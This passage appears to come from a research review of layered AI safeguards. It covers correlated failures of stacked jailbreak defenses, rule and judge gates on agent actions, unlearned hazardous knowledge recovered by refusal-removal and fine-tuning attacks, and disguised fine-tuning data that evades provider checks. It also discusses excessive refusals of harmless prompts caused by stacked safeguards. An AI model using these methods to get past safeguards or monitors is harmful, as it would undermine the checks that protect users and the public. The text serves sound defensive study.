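The researchers then estimated how much of the correlation between safeguards came from difficulty, which they measured separately as the rate at which the attack elicited each behaviour from the unprotected model. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average ρ of the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, it reduced the average by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. The share that difficulty explains therefore depends on the model, and also on the attack, since it was 48% with the second attack on Vicuna.

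The comparison with unprotected runs did not work on Llama-2. The attack elicited only about 15 of the 100 behaviours there, and the three correlations between unprotected runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. After two runs, the results had seemed to confirm the Vicuna finding, but the third removed that support. Such measurements need attacks that succeed fairly often, so they are least informative about the strongest safeguards.

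The correlation that remains after controlling for difficulty might come from a shared mechanism, the test set or the grader. The two probes are the pair most likely to share a mechanism because they read the same network and were trained on the same examples. Their correlation was the highest of the 15 both before controlling for difficulty (0.65) and after (0.27). However, the early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the two probes may correlate partly because both are sensitive to a prompt's subject.

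Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a shared mechanism to explain the failures, since every safeguard surrounds the same model and that model's refusals are easy to bypass. Their results could be explained without a shared mechanism, but don't rule one out. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest testing this by keeping the safeguards fixed and making the model's own refusals more robust. If the model is the shared cause, the correlation between the safeguards should fall.

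A positive ρ is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Karne's claim about explicitness has better support because it rests on experiments that directly changed the suspected cause.

The right repair depends on the cause. If two guards rely on explicit wording, a developer can retrain one of them. If some behaviours are easy to elicit from the model, replacing one weak filter with another may achieve little, and the developer may need to change the model. Durable knowledge removal could do this for behaviours that depend on rare knowledge, but the experiment included no knowledge removal.

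### Every safeguard on the same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed could not answer the second question by attacking each layer separately, so they collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model. They sent all 800 prompts through every safeguard and to Vicuna alone.

Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any prompts, so both results were just Vicuna's own answers. Their correlation of exactly 1 therefore doesn't show that they share a weakness. The token-anomaly filter blocked seven prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30, so four of the seven safeguards had almost no effect on these prompts. The guard, by contrast, blocked 786.

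The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be a poor measure of the protection it adds. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the unprotected model because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation with the unprotected model was 0.52, so it was stopping prompts that would have worked. A developer who didn't test the unprotected model on the same prompts could easily choose the wrong safeguard. These prompt-level results come from a single run, so their exact values are less certain than the pair correlations.

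### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed next let the attack adapt to whole stacks. They compared the results with a prediction based on the separate tests, which was the share of behaviours for which the attack had got past every safeguard in the stack individually.

| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
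| Six safeguards, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

With the guard included, all three figures are too low for the test to distinguish, so the six-layer stack without it is more informative. Multiplying the six separate success rates, which assumes the safeguards fail independently, predicts that 14% of attacks will succeed. The table's prediction of 47% does not assume independence, because it uses the actual list of behaviours that got past each safeguard, but the attack succeeded on 57%. The six layers together did better than the best single layer, which let through 65%, but the improvement was less than half of what the table predicted. None of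 the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

On Llama-2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with a predicted 1.3%. Its best layer alone let through 5.3%. The full seven-layer stack let through none of 300 attempts, though a way past it may still exist.

The prediction makes the stack look safer than it is. The researchers attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to layers that affect each other when they run together, but luck in the search could also explain much of it. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna each succeed on about 74% of behaviours, but both succeed on only about 67%. If a developer treated those runs as tests of two layers, the same method would predict a 67% attack success rate for a stack with no safeguards, when the true rate is 74%. That seven-point gap is about the same size as the gaps for the four real pairs, which are between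 seven and nine points. With six layers, there are more chances for one of the separate searches to miss a behaviour by bad luck.

In an earlier version of the paper, the separate tests instead overestimated how many attacks would succeed. They predicted that 19% would get past the six-layer stack, but the direct attack never did. That version ran each search only once, gave some searches the same random sequence and set its thresholds on the same harmless prompts it later used for testing. The revised experiment corrected all three flaws, so its figures are more reliable, but the reversal shows how much such results depend on the details of the test.

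### More refusals of harmless prompts

Stacking also made the system less useful to ordinary users. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, 60 triggered a refusal from at least one safeguard. If stacking only combined these refusals, the stack would refuse the same 60 prompts. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

The measured refusal rate of 83% is close to the 81% that independent refusals would have produced, but only by coincidence. The separate safeguards refused many of the same prompts, partly because Vicuna itself refused eight of them, and this overlap lowered the expected total from 81% to 60%. Running the layers together then created new refusals, which raised the rate to 83%. The refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the aggregator changes the prompt, so together they can cause refusals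 that neither causes alone. The probes also read activations affected by these changes.

The stack refused 398 of 400 other harmless prompts from a test set designed to reveal excessive refusals. Llama-2 refused half of the original 100 harmless prompts even without safeguards, and with all seven it refused every one.

A developer using this stack on Vicuna would do better to keep only the guard. On its own, the guard let through 3% of the main attacks and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised refusals of harmless prompts to 83%. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the safeguards to cover several designs, including some deliberately similar ones, so a better-chosen stack might refuse fewer harmless prompts.

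### A different attack

The guard let through 19% of attempts in the second attack, compared with 3% in the main one. It did worse even though the second attack tried a median of only 24 prompts per behaviour, while the main one tried 720. Of the attempts that got past the guard, 55 succeeded only with the second attack and six only with the main one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the kind of prompt each attack produces. The guard flagged the main attack's prompts as attempts to bypass safeguards, but the second attack's rewritten requests looked harmless. The same guard did badly on Karne's indirectly worded requests.

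The second attack succeeded on 22% of attempts against unprotected Vicuna, so the guard's 19% is only a small improvement. This comparison is approximate, because the researchers did more searching when attacking a safeguard than when attacking the bare model. The refusal-priming prompt, which had been useless against the main attack, worked best against the second, which succeeded on only 7% of attempts. The full stack's 2% was measured against the main attack and was largely due to the guard.

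The likelihood filter's performance also depended on the attack. It blocked every prompt when the attacker added the same string of improbable text to each request, but it blocked none of the fluent prompts from the main attack. A developer who tested only the first kind of prompt would wrongly conclude that the filter stops every attack.

The finding about correlation did hold under the second attack. Two runs on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded it, by 0.03. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that any measure of diversity applies only to the combination of stack, attacker and model on which it was taken. Their results cover single messages and two small models, and they do not claim that large commercial systems behave the same way.

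Designing an attack for the whole system can matter even more than these figures suggest. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) reported that a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against a layered test system, compared with 0% for a conventional attack.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang's October 2026 study of gates that check an AI agent's actions found a clearer benefit from combining different kinds of safeguard. One gate was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and four were language models acting as judges. All of them checked the same 560 dangerous actions.

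Yang expresses the value of a stack as an effective number of layers:

effective layers = ln(J) / ln(g)

J is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, g is √(p₁p₂). If their misses are independent, J equals p₁p₂ and the result is 2. If the layers have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same actions, the result is 1.

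The two judges mentioned earlier each missed 10.5% of the actions and both missed 5.2%, so together they were worth about 1.3 independent layers. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.25%, which made the pair worth about 2.1 layers. The other pairs showed the same pattern, and misses overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one.

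The difference also appears when a gate joins a stack of three judges. The gate's rules caught 17 to 28 of the dangerous actions that the three judges had missed, depending on which three they were, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but did not improve the stack, because the new rules caught nothing more that the judges had missed.

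These comparisons depend on how an evaluator counts actions that a gate refers to a human. Referrals count as misses in the 17 to 28 and the figures for the cloud rules, but as catches in the 10.5% and 13.4%. One judge referred so many actions that its miss rate was 9.8% with referrals counted as misses and 1.4% with them counted as catches. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the counting method. Referral is a safeguard only if someone reviews the action before the agent carries it out.

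Difficulty is a rival explanation here too, accounting for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses by pairs of judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted referrals. Yang could not tell whether the rest came from a shared mechanism. The results also do not prove that the rules and judges are independent, because they missed too few actions together for precise estimates.

Yang's results and those of Alotaibi and Ahmed are consistent if a second layer helps only when it has different weaknesses from the first and catches enough on its own. The likelihood filter works differently from the guard and the probes, but it blocked none of the fluent prompts, so it added nothing against them. Yang's rules caught most dangerous actions in two of the three collections. In the third, which covered subjects such as cloud identity and databases, they missed 53%, so they would let through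 about half of what another layer missed even if the two layers' misses were independent.

The advantage was also smaller on a set of risky commands that another research team had compiled. Every gate missed most of those commands, and the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody in these tests knew the rules. An attacker who did could write a dangerous action that matches none of them, leaving the stack to depend entirely on its judges.

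## Unlearned knowledge recovered by the methods that remove refusals

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that methods already known for removing refusals also brought back much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from the model, whereas the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked all left that knowledge in place. If the knowledge were gone, an attacker would gain nothing by stopping the model from refusing. Early tests seemed to support this, since unlearned models scored close to chance on WMDP and several standard attacks failed to raise their scores.

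One study used the open model Zephyr-7B to compare two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with a form of refusal training called DPO.

### What the three methods train a model to do

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same question. Łucki's team wrote questions about hazardous biology, paired the correct answer to each with a refusal, and trained the model to prefer the refusal. Let r be the logarithm of the trained model's probability of giving a reply divided by the original model's. It starts at zero and rises as training makes the reply more likely. For each pair, training reduces

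DPO loss = −(1/β) log σ(β[r(refusal) − r(answer)])

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. A model can widen that gap just by making refusals much more likely, so nothing in the formula requires it to lose the answer.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the refusal and keeps only the answer that the model should stop giving:

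NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β r(answer))

If β is 1, this loss is 1.39 at the start and 0.10 once the answer has become 20 times less likely, so further training changes the model less. Plain gradient ascent has no such limit and can continue until the model is useless. Even NPO ruined the models in pilot runs, so the team added a second term that rewards good predictions on harmless text.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Skow and colleagues also tested, works on the model's activations instead of its replies:

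RMU loss = ‖M − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α‖M − M₀‖² on harmless text

Here M stands for the activations at a chosen point in the network, M₀ for the original model's activations at the same point, and u for a fixed random direction. The number c sets the strength of the noise, and α sets the weight given to harmless text. The first term pushes the activations towards noise when the model reads about a hazardous subject, and the second keeps them unchanged otherwise. The trained model writes gibberish when the subject comes up.

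Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as very sensitive to keywords. Once it detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the activations for the rest of the prompt. RMU therefore resembles a guard built into the model, except that it scrambles the answer instead of blocking it. The team excluded ECO, which did better than RMU on WMDP, because they considered it no different from a safety filter. ECO uses a separate detector to spot hazardous prompts and corrupts them before they reach the main model.

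DPO and NPO measure replies and RMU measures activations. None of the three formulas measures whether the weights still contain the facts.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends on one direction in a chat model's activations. The models they tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing this direction made them refuse far less and give unsafe answers. The rest of the model stayed largely the same. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions too.

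In light of later work, the idea that a single direction controls refusal is probably too simple, although the weakness it exposed is real. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence from Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. But pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, and the choice of direction mostly affected how it worded the refusal.

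Refusal training also acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) reports a case study in which a model with no safety training became about as safe as a trained one just by being made more likely to open with a refusal. After those opening tokens, a refusal-trained model predicts text much as it did before the training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training the same way.

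### The same attacks on unlearned models

Łucki's team tested the protected models on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Each question has four options, and the team counted the one the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have refused in conversation. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

| Condition | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
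| Specific activation directions removed | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| A small share of the weights removed | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial text added before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Answers read from inner layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

Before any attack, the three models look equally ignorant. DPO even has the lowest score, although it only teaches refusal.

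Removing directions restored all of the accuracy lost to RMU, about 62% of that lost to DPO and 45% of that lost to NPO. RMU therefore did worse against this attack than DPO, the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. An earlier attack on RMU, which removed a single direction throughout the network, had reached only 54.2%.

The fine-tuning result is the clearest evidence that the knowledge was still there. The ten examples came from general biology material that deliberately excludes the hazardous subjects. After training on them, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly. Ten harmless passages could not have taught it those answers, whereas training on hazardous documents might have. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points. With 1,000 unrelated examples, the hazardous knowledge returned in full under all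 three methods.

Most of these attacks require possession of the weights, but the adversarial text requires them only while an attacker is searching for it. The team found the text using the weights and six questions, and it then worked on other questions as ordinary input.

Higher scores also don't necessarily mean an attacker gets useful help. With some of the added text, the RMU model could converse fluently again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The text that restored the most WMDP accuracy did not always make the model usable in conversation.

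### Where unlearning and refusal training differed

Reading answers from the inner layers, by translating their activations into words, recovered 48.2% accuracy from the DPO model but only 31.8% from the RMU model. DPO and RMU therefore hide knowledge differently, with RMU scrambling the activations that this kind of reading relies on.

That resistance did not protect RMU against the other attacks. Readings and probes measure what the model is computing at that moment, but the weights may hold facts that the scrambled activations do not reveal. Finding nothing with a probe therefore does not show that the knowledge is gone.

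NPO best resisted every attack that changed the model or its input, and Łucki's team saw signs of deeper unlearning in it. But it lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%, so some of NPO's apparent robustness may come from general damage to the model. The DPO model scored 49.7%. The results come from one model of modest size. The team trained the NPO and DPO versions themselves, and better versions might do less damage or resist attacks better.

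### Facts held out of retraining

Fine-tuning on general biology might still teach a model something relevant. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a stricter test using facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Deeb and Roger unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If the model could then recall the held-out facts, it must have kept them through unlearning, because it could not have learned them from the others.

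They also gave an exact definition of removal. Suppose that a model should forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the unlearning worked, the final weights should carry no trace of which year was true. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the true answer and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger measured a recovery rate. This is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

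For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whether the unlearning method was RMU, training on wrong answers or a form of gradient ascent. The facts came from WMDP, MMLU and a set of historical dates, and the main model was Llama 3 8B. The rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge was still there even after allowing for them. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original's margin over chance.

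Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's performance on other material fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the model's knowledge of the dates.

The result was different for the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35%, though recovery from RMU remained high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. They tested only one such set of facts, but the result is a reason for caution about the experiments across languages by Xiang and colleagues and by Skow and colleagues. Those experiments also used facts that the researchers had taught the models, and knowledge of weapons from pretraining could be harder to unlearn.

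Failing this test is good evidence that a method only hid the facts. Passing it doesn't prove they are gone, because a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so that recovering some would not help recover the others. In one check, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid particular birthdays while still giving others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The test also needs separate facts, so it would be hard to apply to a general skill such as programming.

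### Unlearning only what is specific to a fact

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers an explanation for why the hidden facts return so easily. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" either by forgetting the fact or by losing the concept of a capital. Sondej and Yang calculated that the change that would unlearn this fact would also weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. An attacker who trains the model on other facts repairs the general damage, which also restores the original fact.

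In 50 trials, unlearning that happened before the model's general performance had worsened by 0.1% usually withstood a later attack, but an attack could usually reverse unlearning that happened after that point.

Their own method, CIR, finds patterns that many texts have in common and excludes them from each change to the weights, so each change mainly affects what is specific to the unwanted fact. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with an attack like Deeb and Roger's. On biology questions, accuracy after the attack stayed close to chance. They report that CIR lowered this accuracy 80 times as much as circuit breaking, the best earlier method they tried. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful content.

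The eightyfold advantage is mostly due to how little the older method, circuit breaking, achieved. Accuracy on a four-option test can fall by at most 75 percentage points before it reaches chance, so circuit breaking must have lowered it by less than one point. The biology test also had only 112 questions. Sondej and Yang say that protecting a real model would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that a public collection of those facts would itself be a security risk.

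*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reported less favourable results from an outside test of CIR, which improved resistance to retraining but still allowed some recovery. Adding the paper's own method, MCU, to CIR further lowered accuracy after the attack.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if unlearning looked perfect from a model's outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their outputs were almost indistinguishable, even on Korean text. When they then trained both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one.

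A model that started with random weights was also trained to copy the English-only model. It matched the outputs equally well, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. The two copies behaved alike before the attack, so testing their outputs could not have shown which one still had traces of Korean in its weights.

This suggests a two-step method. A developer first unlearns the unwanted knowledge in the usual shallow way, then uses distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the old model's outputs. The new model picks up the behaviour in those outputs but not the knowledge that the old model retains without showing. In the experiments with Korean and with arithmetic, the new models relearned much more slowly than models with unlearning alone, and some relearned almost as slowly as models whose training data had never included the subject. Comparison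 with such models is a more demanding test than counting training steps without a baseline, and by that test distillation after unlearning comes closer to durable removal than the other methods.

Distilling into a fresh model takes almost as much computation as training one. Lee's team also tried UNDO, a version that needs less. It partly randomises the old model's weights, then repairs the model by distillation. More randomness gives more protection but makes the repair take more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

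Those figures come from very small models with artificial tasks. On WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, UNDO slowed relearning under seven kinds of attack but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU score. The team thinks the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. A developer with more computing power could check this, perhaps with little extra computation if it already planned to distil the model.

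### Other attempts and who tested them

Several other methods try to make unlearning withstand retraining. TAR simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that small changes to a model's weights undo unlearning done with ordinary NPO. The variant NPO-SAM trains the model to behave the same way after such changes, and the survey reports that it matches TAR's robustness.

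Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, broke both methods, and every other unlearning method they tried, by varying how fast the model learned. TAR would have seemed robust if they had tested only the slowest speed, at which the model scored just 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 training steps. At the other speeds it passed 60% within about 65 to 125 steps.

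This attack trained on hazardous biology, so it doesn't show that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. It also raised an unprotected Llama model's score from 48% to over 60%, which suggests that some of the gain was new learning.

Rosati's team also built a defence that makes the weights so hard to adjust that ordinary training breaks the model. The defence doesn't remove any knowledge, and the team proved that a well-informed attacker could undo it by making the model larger. They therefore recommend looking for defences that do more than slow training down.

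Three further methods have results from their developers:

- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a technique called BECON to NPO. After retraining on 60 hazardous samples, Zephyr scored 36% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 63% for NPO alone.
- *Erase or Hide?* (2025) presents SSIUU, which tries to stop a model from growing new neurons' worth of suppression on top of intact knowledge.
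- *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate another one that has instructions to refuse. It is called unlearning, but what the model learns is to refuse.

| Method | Attack | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDO | Retraining on the removed subject | Slower relearning, with a clear advantage only on small artificial tasks | Its developers |
| CIR | Retraining on other facts from the same subject | Biology score stayed near chance | Its developers |
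| CIR | Retraining | Better than without it, but some knowledge returned | *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* |
| TAR and NPO-SAM | Retraining on hazardous biology at several speeds | Both passed 60% | Rosati and colleagues |
| NPO with BECON | Retraining on hazardous samples | 36%, against 63% for NPO alone | Its developers |
| SSIUU | Retraining on two sets of general facts | More robust than the other methods tested | Its developers |
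| DUET | A prompt to ignore earlier instructions | Scores on the removed subject stayed low | Its developers |

The methods that outsiders have tested did worse than their developers' results suggested. This is a reason to be cautious about the untested methods, but it doesn't show that they will fail. DUET has the weakest evidence because its test used only prompts, and the attacks in Łucki's experiment were much stronger than that.

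### Whether unlearning and refusals are two layers

Shallow unlearning and refusal training are better counted as one layer of defense than as two when an attacker has the weights. Both leave the knowledge in the model and control access to it with a small change, which the same kinds of attack reverse. Like Karne's work on explicitness, this shared vulnerability is stronger evidence of a common-mode failure than a correlation alone.

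However, each copy of Zephyr had only one of the two protections, so the experiment did not test them together. In a model with both, different directions might control refusal and unlearning, and an attacker would then have to find and remove both directions. Fine-tuning on a few harmless examples would probably weaken both protections at once, since it worked against each separately.

Shallow unlearning may still add some protection against someone who can only write prompts, because refusal training responds to signs of harmful intent, while RMU responds to the subject. A politely worded question about a dangerous virus might get past the refusals, as Karne's indirect requests did, but still contain the technical terms that make an RMU model produce gibberish. A question that also avoids those terms might get past both.

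A developer could measure how much unlearning and refusal training add to each other by sending the same prompts to four copies of a model, one with neither protection, one with each alone and one with both. If the copy with both gives harmful answers about as often as the better of the two copies with one protection, the second protection has added almost nothing. The developer should then fine-tune all four copies on a few harmless examples and repeat the comparison, because fine-tuning may remove both protections even if they work separately against prompts.

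## Fine-tuning access to models hosted by their developer

Most of the attacks on Łucki's unlearned models required the attacker to have the weights. Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer change a model's weights without having them, though the developer can check the result at several points.

### What customers can change and what developers still control

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes the usual process. A customer uploads at least ten examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. OpenAI updates the weights of a copy of the model so that it gives similar answers, and the customer then uses the copy like any other OpenAI model. On Microsoft's cloud, customers can also adjust the training settings and tune the same copy again later, according to the company's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

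Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes another method, for reasoning models. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program or another model that scores answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To check such a job, the developer has to examine both the prompts and what the grader rewards.

The table shows what OpenAI and Microsoft have published about their controls. The Microsoft entries for training data and the tuned copy come from Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4.

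| Control | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may fine-tune | Active existing customers, until January 2027 | Azure customers, but GPT-5 only by invitation |
| Training data | A moderation system can reject the file | A check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm can stop the job |
| Tuned copy | Tests in 13 categories, with a pass mark for each | Simulated conversations that test for the same four harms |
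| Use of the copy | Monitoring, delayed answers and blocks on individual users | Filters on prompts and answers, which customers can configure |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI lists only GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions for supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft offers a wider choice, including several open models, and in May 2026 it made GPT-5 fine-tuning a full product, with access by invitation only. Tessl, a software company, reports that Google still sells fine-tuning of Gemini and Amazon still sells fine-tuning of Claude.

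### Two safeguards in the weights being updated

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces

fine-tuning loss = −Σ log p(answer | prompt)

where p is the probability that the copy gives the customer's answer to the customer's prompt, and Σ adds up the examples. The formula rewards only similarity to those answers. It has no term for refusing harmful requests or for keeping unlearned knowledge hidden, so training can undo both as a side effect. In Łucki's experiment on an open model, ten unrelated examples were enough to bring back much of the unlearned knowledge.

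Fine-tuning a model does not change the weights of a separate guard model. It does not change a probe's weights either, but the probe is less certain to keep working because it was trained on the original model's activations, which fine-tuning may shift.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning affects refusals. They put 330 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and to the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share graded 5 before and after fine-tuning.

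| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 without toxic content, but meant to weaken refusals | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals and cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's checks at the time did not stop any of the attacks. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses, which may be true of the skills customers usually want to teach but was not true of GPT-3.5's refusals.

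An outside classifier would still help after such an update. Suppose it misses one harmful answer in ten, independently of the model's refusals. With the figures for ten harmful examples, 0.18% of harmful requests would succeed before fine-tuning and 8.9% afterwards. That is almost fifty times as many, because the classifier would be the only layer still working.

### Erosion that nobody intended

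The Alpaca and Dolly results show that fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. These datasets contain ordinary instructions and answers, which a company might use to make a chatbot more helpful. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. Refusals weakened most consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so an average across all subjects could hide a serious gap in one of them.

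*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found similar erosion in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on maths problems, sentiment labels or code. The erosion was greater when the data also contained harmful examples. *SafeCOMM* (2025) studied the same problem in models adapted for telecommunications.

Recent evidence on hosted models is scarcer. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) included five harmless datasets among the fine-tuning jobs they ran through OpenAI's service. A model fine-tuned on one of these, a set of Kashmiri text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not especially helpful or coherent.

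A customer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards has no reason to hide it, so testing the fine-tuned copy with a standard set of harmful requests should reveal much of the damage. The developer's classifiers can also still screen the copy's conversations. This kind of accident mainly weakens refusals, and perhaps any shallow unlearning too.

### Deliberate misuse and disguised training data

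An attacker chooses training examples to weaken the safeguards. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), training on 300 harmful examples raised attack success on five instruction-tuned models from near zero to over 96%. Openly harmful examples are also the easiest to detect. In a 2023 test by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21% of 100 harmful training answers, but GPT-4 flagged all of them. Neither flagged any of the ten training examples without toxic content.

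Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The training examples looked harmless individually, and all eight attacks evaded the existing checks. Disguised training data can pass a provider's data checks and also make the tuned model's later exchanges unreadable to classifiers.

A single training file could then cause a common-mode failure of the data check, the refusals, any shallow unlearning and the classifiers. In the earlier calculation, the classifier stopped nine in ten harmful answers. Without it, the success rate would rise from 8.9% to 88.8%.

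Durable knowledge removal should withstand fine-tuning, because the attacker would have to teach the model the missing subject through the training examples and so would already need the material. Experiments described later, on models trained without the hazardous data, show how much fine-tuning this takes.

None of the studies described here tested this whole chain. Egler and colleagues confirmed that their attacks produced harmful answers to standard requests, but they did not test unlearned models and left run-time classifiers to future work. The joint failure is an inference from results for the separate layers.

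### Adding safety examples and limiting changes to the model

A provider can mix refusal examples into every customer's training data. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5. The following shares of answers received the highest harm grade.

| Customer's data | Before fine-tuning | No safety examples | Best result with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% |
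| 10 examples without toxic content | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% |

The safety examples helped in every case but never restored the original level, and adding more did not always help. With Alpaca, 500 safety examples gave the 19.7% in the table, while 1,000 gave 22.1%.

The provider also runs the training, so it can penalise changes that move the copy too far from the original model. *Learning to Stay Safe* reports that a fixed penalty gave only partial protection, while one that adapted during training kept attack success close to its starting level even when all the training data was harmful. Such penalties suit hosted models better than downloaded ones, because someone who has downloaded a model can train it without the penalty.

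*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues for strengthening the model before any customer tunes it. Data filters miss examples that are not openly harmful, and repairing a tuned copy is hard because the provider may not know which examples caused the damage or whether the customer will tune the copy again.

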